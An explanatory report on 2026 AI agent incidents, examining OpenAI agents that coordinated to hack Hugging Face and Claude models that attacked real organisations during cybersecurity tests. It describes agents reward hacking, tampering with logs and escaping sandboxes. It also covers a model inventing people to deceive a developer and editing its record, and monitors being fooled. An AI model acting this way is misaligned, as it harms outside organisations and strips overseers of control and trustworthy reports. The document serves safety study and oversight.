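METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and Mills's total includes some, so the two numbers measure different things. OpenAI has also disclosed six reports of behaviour it calls "unexpected or concerning", a category that could cover almost anything (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Even with an agreed definition, people could count incidents differently. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack an outside company, which could be counted as one incident or as hundreds.

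The total number of runs or hours of use is also missing, so the failure rate is unknown. If "tens of thousands" of episodes means 30,000, the rate would be one in ten across 300,000 runs but one in 1,000 across 30 million. Mills reports only that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and real use adds an unknown number to that. The one rate in the article comes from a set of Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. The agent couldn't complete its task in those tests without escaping, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work.

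Incident counts can rise because people use agents more, even if the agents behave no worse. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports 698 incidents in public transcripts and a fivefold rise in six months. During part of that period, between January and mid-February 2026, Claude Code's user base doubled. If the use of agents grew fourfold while incidents grew fivefold, the number of incidents per use rose by only a quarter. People are also more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one.

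METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes company monitoring that caught many cases of harmful behaviour but was uneven in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes.

Outsiders sometimes find the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced OpenAI's agents through edits to a chemistry wiki and a university's public web statistics, and that the activity was more widespread than people had believed. Many website owners would have trouble doing the same. Of the 30 agents in the index, six identify themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable details that a site could use to recognise them. A company that improves its monitoring will probably report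 more incidents even if its agents behave no worse.

### Figures that would give a rate

OpenAI has published one count that comes closer to a rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many during deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most severe kind. If there were 20 million runs, the rule of three would put the rate of severe cases below about 1 in 7 million, assuming the monitor missed none. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything employees reported separately, but employees could also miss misbehaviour that an agent hid well.

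Anyone who wants to turn a count of incidents into a rate needs three more numbers. If k is the number of incidents found, N the number of runs, c the share of runs that the company monitors and d the share of failures that its monitor catches, then

rate ≈ k / (N × c × d)

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor finds 12 payments to wrong accounts among 3 million. Its monitor checks a random half of all payments and catches 60% of the bad ones that testers plant. The true number is then probably around 40, or 13 per million, compared with 4 per million from the raw count. Because the estimate is based on only 12 cases, the 95% interval is wide, at about 7 to 23 per million. The vendor's report would also have to separate tests from real use, failed attempts from successes, and mild failures from severe ones.

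Companies already have much of this information. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and put average use at 20 hours a week, so it can count both sessions and hours. It could publish those counts beside its incident counts without new research. The detection rate d is harder to establish, because planted failures may be easier to catch than those of an agent that hides what it does. The field's youth could explain that gap, but the denominators are missing mostly because companies haven't disclosed them.

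Investigators need more detailed records to explain why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools, because public reports leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning and browser history. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

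Outside access still depends on the companies' consent. In METR's spring assessment, any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and participants could redact private information about themselves. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced how it designed the assessment and which redactions it challenged. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site at the company. If the terms allow it, these assessors could plant failures among real runs and publish the share that OpenAI's monitors catch.

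## Case reports from the agent incidents of 2026

Investigators can learn more about why an agent failed by reconstructing a single case from its actions and written reasoning than by counting incidents. A case report can show that a kind of failure is possible and how several causes combined to produce it, but not how common it is, because people investigate a case only after something has gone wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published long reports on agents that attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and both companies changed their explanations as they learned more.

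### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI intended many of the agents in this training to work offline and alone. On 12 May, one of them left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by the end of the month agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next episode didn't know how significant it was.

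On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed an internal system that many test runs shared. OpenAI's security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the agents' messages. The company then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

One of these was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code called a flag. By 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks had set up a new message board. They divided the work, broke into an application on the cloud service Modal, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security alerts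 detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt then examined the most active week, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

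According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Some agents had read about the benchmark online and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. An earlier account, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), reported instead that the agents had obtained information that raised their scores.

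The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the messages and 1,300 transcripts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of these agents had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that the team doesn't believe the agent deceived them but can't confirm this. The inquiry also focused on 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI remains the main source on how the behaviour developed in May and June.

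### From a security repair to a search for motives

OpenAI first treated the July crash as a security problem. It repaired the system and carried on, but within days the agents were communicating again. In August, the company concluded that the later breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security (CyberScoop, 2026). It named four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

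The evidence on persistence comes from the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, because agents on hard tasks also run for longer, which gives them more time to find a message board.

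OpenAI's training records support the account of reward hacking. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and the training rewarded some of this. But a rising trend in one run can't show what the agents would have done without that training.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a task that no agent could complete honestly and notes from other agents explaining what to do. None of its eight released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to such an attack, although the model came from a different company than the one in the real attack and the exploits were much easier.

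The message board also changed how individual agents behaved. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was probably unauthorised, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Because agents on the same board can respond in opposite ways, a test of one or two runs is a poor guide to what hundreds will do.

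### The causes across seven dimensions

All seven dimensions of safety appear in the case, though privacy appears only as a harm.

| Dimension | Part in the Hugging Face incident |
| --- | --- |
| Reliability | Agents misjudged how OpenAI scored the test and kept attacking for no benefit. |
| Alignment | Agents cheated, and went far outside the task when they couldn't solve it. |
| Security | Shared software had undiscovered flaws, and agents trusted instructions from unknown senders. |
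| Resistance to misuse | OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards against hacking in order to measure the models' ability. |
| Privacy | Agents took private data and copied some of it to a public dataset. |
| Group behaviour | Agents pooled discoveries, divided up the work and talked one another past their doubts. |
| Oversight with accountability | OpenAI didn't monitor the agents' reasoning in these tests, and warnings from May didn't lead to an early response. |

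The causes also made one another worse. An agent prone to cheating could do little alone, and a message board is harmless if agents use it only for their assigned work. The combination of the two let an agent with a dubious plan find hundreds of helpers.

OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them without the protections that its customers' agents have. This resembles a common-cause failure, since one decision about how to run the test removed several safeguards at once. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and harness can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it had improved the monitors with hindsight, so this result may overstate their effectiveness.

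The Hugging Face breach is also evidence that people left known methods unused. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of agents in many large training runs and in most of its internal coding work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while, and that nobody can patch every escape that a creative AI might find. More experience might improve the patches, but OpenAI could have switched on its monitors without any new discovery.

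### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases where Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had left the connection open.

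In August, Anthropic found a fourth case among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. The second search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
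| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, early version | Entered an outsider's system and read one person's details, after trying eight times to quit an impossible task | As part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | As a real company that had agreed to take part |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As part of a simulated internet |
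| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | As simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |

The first search found six runs that attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500 of the runs where a model might have got online. This isn't a failure rate for Claude, because most of those runs may not have had both an open connection and a task that the model couldn't finish.

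All four models worked alone and kept to the goal of the exercise. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, an important difference from OpenAI's case. But the attacks were sustained. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had written that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real company, and suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

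By 9 September, Anthropic had withdrawn this interpretation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively) and recklessness. It says it shouldn't have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

The company changed its view after rerunning parts of the incidents with small changes. In one experiment, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the material that the model had received from outside systems, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to be evidence that the systems were real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but apparently not after it had committed to a plan.

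Researchers also returned to the moment before Mythos 5 settled on publishing the malicious software, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said so rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went on with out-of-bounds actions about 45% of the time in either case. A blunt statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route every time. (In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.)

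Reminders about the limits of the task worked only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An instruction at the start of a long job may therefore have little effect hundreds of steps later, even if it is still in the model's context.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely responded to different things. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, so evidence of this made no difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. This suggests that Opus 4.7 mistook being able to reach a system for having permission to attack it.

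The internal research model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but it turned out to be unusual. When researchers reran the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the attack could have continued for much longer.

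Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When they said that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. Together with the unsolved tasks at OpenAI, these results make the lack of an honest way to quit one of the better-supported causes in both companies' cases, and it is also one of the easiest to fix.

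None of these methods shows what a model actually believed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as private and 13% otherwise, so its answers depended partly on who it expected to read them. Tools that inspect the model's inner workings detected faint signs of doubt behind its confident statements, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive. The reruns are stronger evidence because they compare what the model did under different conditions.

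### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified a training decision that probably contributed. Before releasing Mythos 5, the company trained two versions. One practised on tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The other did not train on these tasks, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions.

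Employees found the second version much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the practice tasks made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version, but now calls removing the practice tasks a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness.

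A later experiment supports this. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midpoint with more alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 at the midpoint. The new version had a broader set of tasks than the one Anthropic had rejected, so the comparison can't show exactly how much rejecting those tasks worsened the released model.

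Pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. In this case, a reasonable explanation for the gap is that the field is young, since the company has now added such a test, though it expects that other gaps remain.

### The attempt to reproduce the behaviour

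For the new test, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. It counted how many of 150 runs involved a model doing something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
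| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, did far better than it did. But they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The results are more consistent with Mythos 5 being unusually bad than with Claude models steadily improving.

Anthropic warns against taking the percentages as rates for ordinary use. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work presents an agent with an impossible task and unclear limits. The models were also right when they concluded that the exercise was simulated, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that conclusion. The result is less worrying if they can reliably tell a simulation from reality, but the original incidents show why this is risky to assume.

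A second group of tests gave agents software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the behaviour also occurs in agents whose job isn't hacking. Anthropic still considers attacks like those in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, partly because its products have further safeguards.

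Those safeguards had mixed results on the recorded incidents. Newer monitors that can halt a run reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The same product had blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's planted test. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many actions in an attack are harmless on their own, but they show how much a safeguard's performance can vary.

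### A third case, with internet access switched on

On 4 August, AISI reported another incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts that, in the worst run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a real developer to approve it. When somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

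This case weakens any explanation that depends on a false statement about internet access. It also involved deception of real people, which Anthropic hadn't found in its own four cases. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

The AISI case is unusual because the total number of runs is known. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found harmful or unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs. That is a rate of 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%), compared with one in 79 runs for the other models. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5's rate was almost four times its rate in the AISI runs. The two tests used different set-ups and definitions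 of harm, so neither rate would predict how the model behaves in a third test. According to The Record, AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks from September, but had published no findings by early December. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's own report. Anthropic's revised explanation of the four incidents is therefore still based on the company's own analysis.

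### Lost control, poor security or the wrong word

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI regards the OpenAI case as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI. Its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* (2026) stresses that nobody directed the agents' individual steps, and that more capable systems may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

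Whether OpenAI lost control depends on what control means. Its agents attacked outside systems for several days, and the company didn't connect them to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the runs. The panel correctly replies that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones, though the case doesn't show that people would fail, either.

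Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, puts more weight on ordinary security. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Khlaaf has audited systems for nuclear plants, where engineers often physically disconnect critical machines from the internet. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

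Cotra accepts the need for better isolation but told Axios that relying on it alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be more capable in six months. The experiments partly support both positions, since they show that a model's training and its surroundings both matter. Anthropic's reward-hacking model attacked in a simulation where other models didn't, while OpenAI's ordinary harness greatly reduced the same kind of behaviour without retraining. Isolation can work even if nobody understands the model's motives, but most commercial agents need access to outside systems to do their jobs.

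Techdirt objects to calling the agents "rogue" because it thinks the word misleadingly treats software as human. By late September the word was common enough to appear in the title of a US Senate hearing where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). "Rogue" suggests rebellion, which is a poor description of Anthropic's cases because those models were still trying to complete the exercises they had been given. It describes OpenAI's cases only slightly better. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks to help the group, but the group had formed around the goal of passing the test. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the agents as pursuing success at their tasks in ways that OpenAI hadn't intended.

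An agent can do serious harm while pursuing exactly the goal it was trained to pursue, so its behaviour is dangerous even if "rogue" is the wrong word for it. But the word can draw attention away from the people who chose the training, reduced the safeguards and left the connections open. Those decisions are the causes that the companies can change most directly.

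## What experts agree on and how they explain the gaps

Seven weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should do next. Expert agreement is weaker evidence about agents than an experiment or an incident report, because it depends on who takes part. But experts can compare gaps across many studies, and they have suggested why the gaps exist.

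### The Singapore research agenda

The meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 and led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The document builds on the previous year's edition, the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. It covers technical research but not policy. A draft went to a steering committee of 14 people and to everyone at the conference, and was revised over several rounds of comments. The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as academics and staff of government institutes.

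The contributors divide the research into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers how engineers specify, build and check a system before release, and control covers how they monitor it and intervene afterwards. Societal resilience means preparing for the failures that happen anyway. The contributors made resilience a separate area this year because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention isn't enough.

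The report lists six priorities for AI agents in the economy. A companion report covers how companies should manage agents. The contributors didn't use the seven dimensions of safety, so the table's last column is an interpretation.

| Priority for agents | Area | Dimension it would mainly serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design agents to work safely and confine them to sandboxes, so that mistakes stay contained | Development | Reliability |
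| Build benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use | Risk assessment | Reliability |
| Defend agents against prompt injection | Development | Security |
| Monitor agents while they run, with the ability to intervene | Control | Oversight with accountability |
| Test groups of agents by attacking them | Development | Group behaviour |
| Identify and authenticate agents, so that people can trace their actions | Societal resilience | Oversight with accountability |

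Alignment, resistance to misuse and privacy are missing from this list. The report covers alignment under loss of control, where the priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. It covers misuse under cyberattacks, weapons and child safety. The contributors note that an agent is often more likely to comply with a harmful request than the same model working as a chatbot, so a developer can't rely on chatbot tests alone. None of the report's seven policy areas is about privacy, even though many agents can open their users' email and files.

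The contributors describe ways that work on one dimension can affect another, but none of the six priorities is to study these effects. If developers train a model until a monitor stops objecting to its written reasoning, the model may learn to disguise its plans instead of changing them. Training meant to improve alignment would then weaken oversight. The contributors also want research on how to make models more truthful without making them more willing to give out dangerous information.

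### Agents in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts worked on it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It came out in February 2026 but covers research published before December 2025, so it does not cover the agent incidents of 2026.

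Its writers found few systematic evaluations of agents' reliability and no standard way to do them. Researchers had studied groups of software agents for decades, but it was unclear how much of that work applies to agents based on language models. Agents that share a model or a tool could all fail in the same way, though there was little evidence of this from systems in use. The writers also expected liability to be hard to assign when several agents are involved, because investigators may be unable to tell when and how the failure happened.

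The experts agree much more about what to study than about how bad the outcome could be. They disagree most about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

### A survey of research priorities

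O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 (about 10%) took part. Each person chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving an area would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

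O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, so the maximum score was 25. The table shows the top five areas and two others that concern agents, with the number of raters in parentheses.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
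| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 7 | Measuring and evaluating groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |

A small change in the ratings could alter the order at the top. If one of the three people who gave the first area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. More people rated agent monitoring, and that result has held up well. The survey closed in March 2025, 16 months before the Hugging Face attack, which came from tests where OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning.

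The importance ratings also depended on a threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion in costs. An agent that reveals a medical appointment or pays forged invoices is unlikely to reach that threshold, so the ratings are a poor guide to everyday failures. The tractability ratings assumed a limit of $10 million over two years, which counted against slow or expensive work. Four raters gave access control and secure interfaces 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability.

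### How the choice of experts affects the answers

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each research area. People tend to study what they consider important, and high ratings could bring their field more money. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether participants favoured their own work. Only one participant reported working mainly for a government.

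The Singapore contributors had agreed to attend a conference on AI safety, and nearly all of them work for AI companies, universities, governments or organisations concerned with AI. Few represent the ordinary businesses that use agents. The contributors report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that they don't all rank them the same way. When writers revise a document until most participants accept it, they are likely to soften or drop disputed points.

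The Singapore report and the International AI Safety Report aren't independent, either. Bengio also sat on the Singapore steering committee, along with three senior advisers to the international report. This overlap makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence, since both could miss the same thing.

The organisers' choice of experts affects how the problems are ranked more than which problems are listed. Anyone can check whether a reliable defence against prompt injection exists, but whether research on such a defence deserves more money than research on privacy depends on whom the organisers ask.

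### Three kinds of open problem

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the open problems into three kinds. Some remain open because researchers lack scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because the most advanced AI doesn't fit established risk management. In the rest, people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it, or do it badly.

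Experts have not agreed, for example, on how to use tests of a model to predict what happens when several agents interact. Most assessments examine one model by itself. A firm could therefore know its own invoice agent well and still have no accepted way to predict how it will deal with a paper supplier's agent.

The conflict with established practice is clearest in the search for hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team of engineers examines a process by asking what would happen if a quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, were absent, too high or too low. This works well when the designers know what each part is supposed to do. But an agent can choose different steps for each invoice, and the danger may come from a combination nobody thought to examine. Ziosi and colleagues describe this problem for advanced AI in general, but it is especially serious for agents.

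People agree that AI agents should be monitored after release, but they fail to put this into practice. Developers and their customers could keep activity logs, collect complaints and report flaws to a central body, which would make patterns of failure easier to spot. Ziosi and colleagues found that such practices are voluntary, inconsistent and rarely standardised, and they ask what incentives would change this.

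Ziosi and colleagues label 29 problems before turning to mitigation. Thirteen are conflicts with established risk management, ten are failures of application and only six are due to a lack of consensus. The proportions depend on how they divided up the problems, and they warn that a topic with few listed problems may be poorly understood. One of them, Stephen Casper, also helped write the Singapore and international reports, so this group of experts also overlaps with the others. Still, the count suggests that more scientific research alone wouldn't close all the gaps.

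These labels describe the gaps but don't fully explain them. Experts may lack consensus because the field is young, and a failure of application may be due to neglect. A conflict with established practice could mean that risk managers need time to adapt their methods, or that those methods will never fit some agents. There are four main explanations, and more than one could be true.

### Too little experience

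David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a new technology before they know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a firm can easily redesign its invoice agent in the first month, when it has no record of fraud to learn from. Three years later it knows which frauds succeed, but its staff, suppliers and accounting software have adapted to the agent.

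The International AI Safety Report describes a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may impose rules that don't work or do harm, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm in the meantime.

If the gaps exist because the field is young, experience with agents should gradually fill them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. People would then have time to learn from small failures before they relied on agents for critical work. The limited evidence on safeguards also fits this explanation. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many safeguards are too new for anyone to have a long record of how well they work in practice.

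However, agents may change faster than people can learn about them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing an update between editions because a yearly report couldn't keep up. According to the 2026 edition, the length of the tasks that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a researcher who spent three years studying agents on half-hour tasks would finish when agents could complete tasks of nearly 18 hours, and the results might no longer apply.

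The number of incidents rises with use, so it can't show whether experience is helping. Evidence for this explanation would be a failure rate per task that keeps falling as use accumulates, including after model updates. Coding would be a good place to look, because agents have done so much of it. If the rate went back up with every new model, lessons from one model wouldn't be carrying over to the next.

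### Autonomy that can't be made safe enough

Some gaps may never close, and people would then have to decide which agents not to build. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025), makes this case.

One scale of AI agent autonomy has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

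Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news reports to see how each level affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that the risks to people increase as users give up control. In a simple program, an error produces only a wrong answer, but at a higher level it can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool and then make a series of further errors. They also describe how consistency can conflict with privacy, because a developer would probably need to record and compare an agent's interactions to keep it consistent across many tasks and users.

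Their argument doesn't require a proof that safe autonomy is impossible. Complete freedom to write and run code gives an agent a possible way to override human control, so the very feature that makes it fully autonomous weakens the main protection against its mistakes. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave a person some control. (Rice's theorem offers only limited support for permanent limits, because engineers can still build particular agents that they can check.)

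The main difficulty is deciding which agents are fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues define them as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run code, usually within limits set by a harness. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how good those limits are, and engineers can improve the limits. Less human control doesn't always mean more danger. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did.

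Mitchell and colleagues compared possible harms but did not measure failure rates. A direct test would involve running one model on the same jobs at several levels of autonomy, with the best available safeguards at each level. If serious failures stayed more common at the highest level after years of work on different designs, a permanent limit would become more likely. A fully autonomous agent that failed no more often than a supervised one would be strong evidence against such a limit.

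### Known methods left unused

Another possibility is that people already know how to prevent many failures but don't do so. The Singapore Consensus says that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, such as better instructions, further training, deliberate attacks to find weaknesses, and monitoring. It adds that researchers had predicted some of the most prominent incidents and known for years how to reduce the risk, but that market incentives weren't enough to make companies act.

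The agent incidents that followed support this view. OpenAI had monitors but didn't use them in the tests where the attack began, and Anthropic's models reached real systems through an internet connection that should have been closed. Research on groups of AI systems may also be going unused. The Singapore contributors report progress in training simpler AI systems to cooperate more reliably, but say that nobody has yet applied these techniques to the most advanced models.

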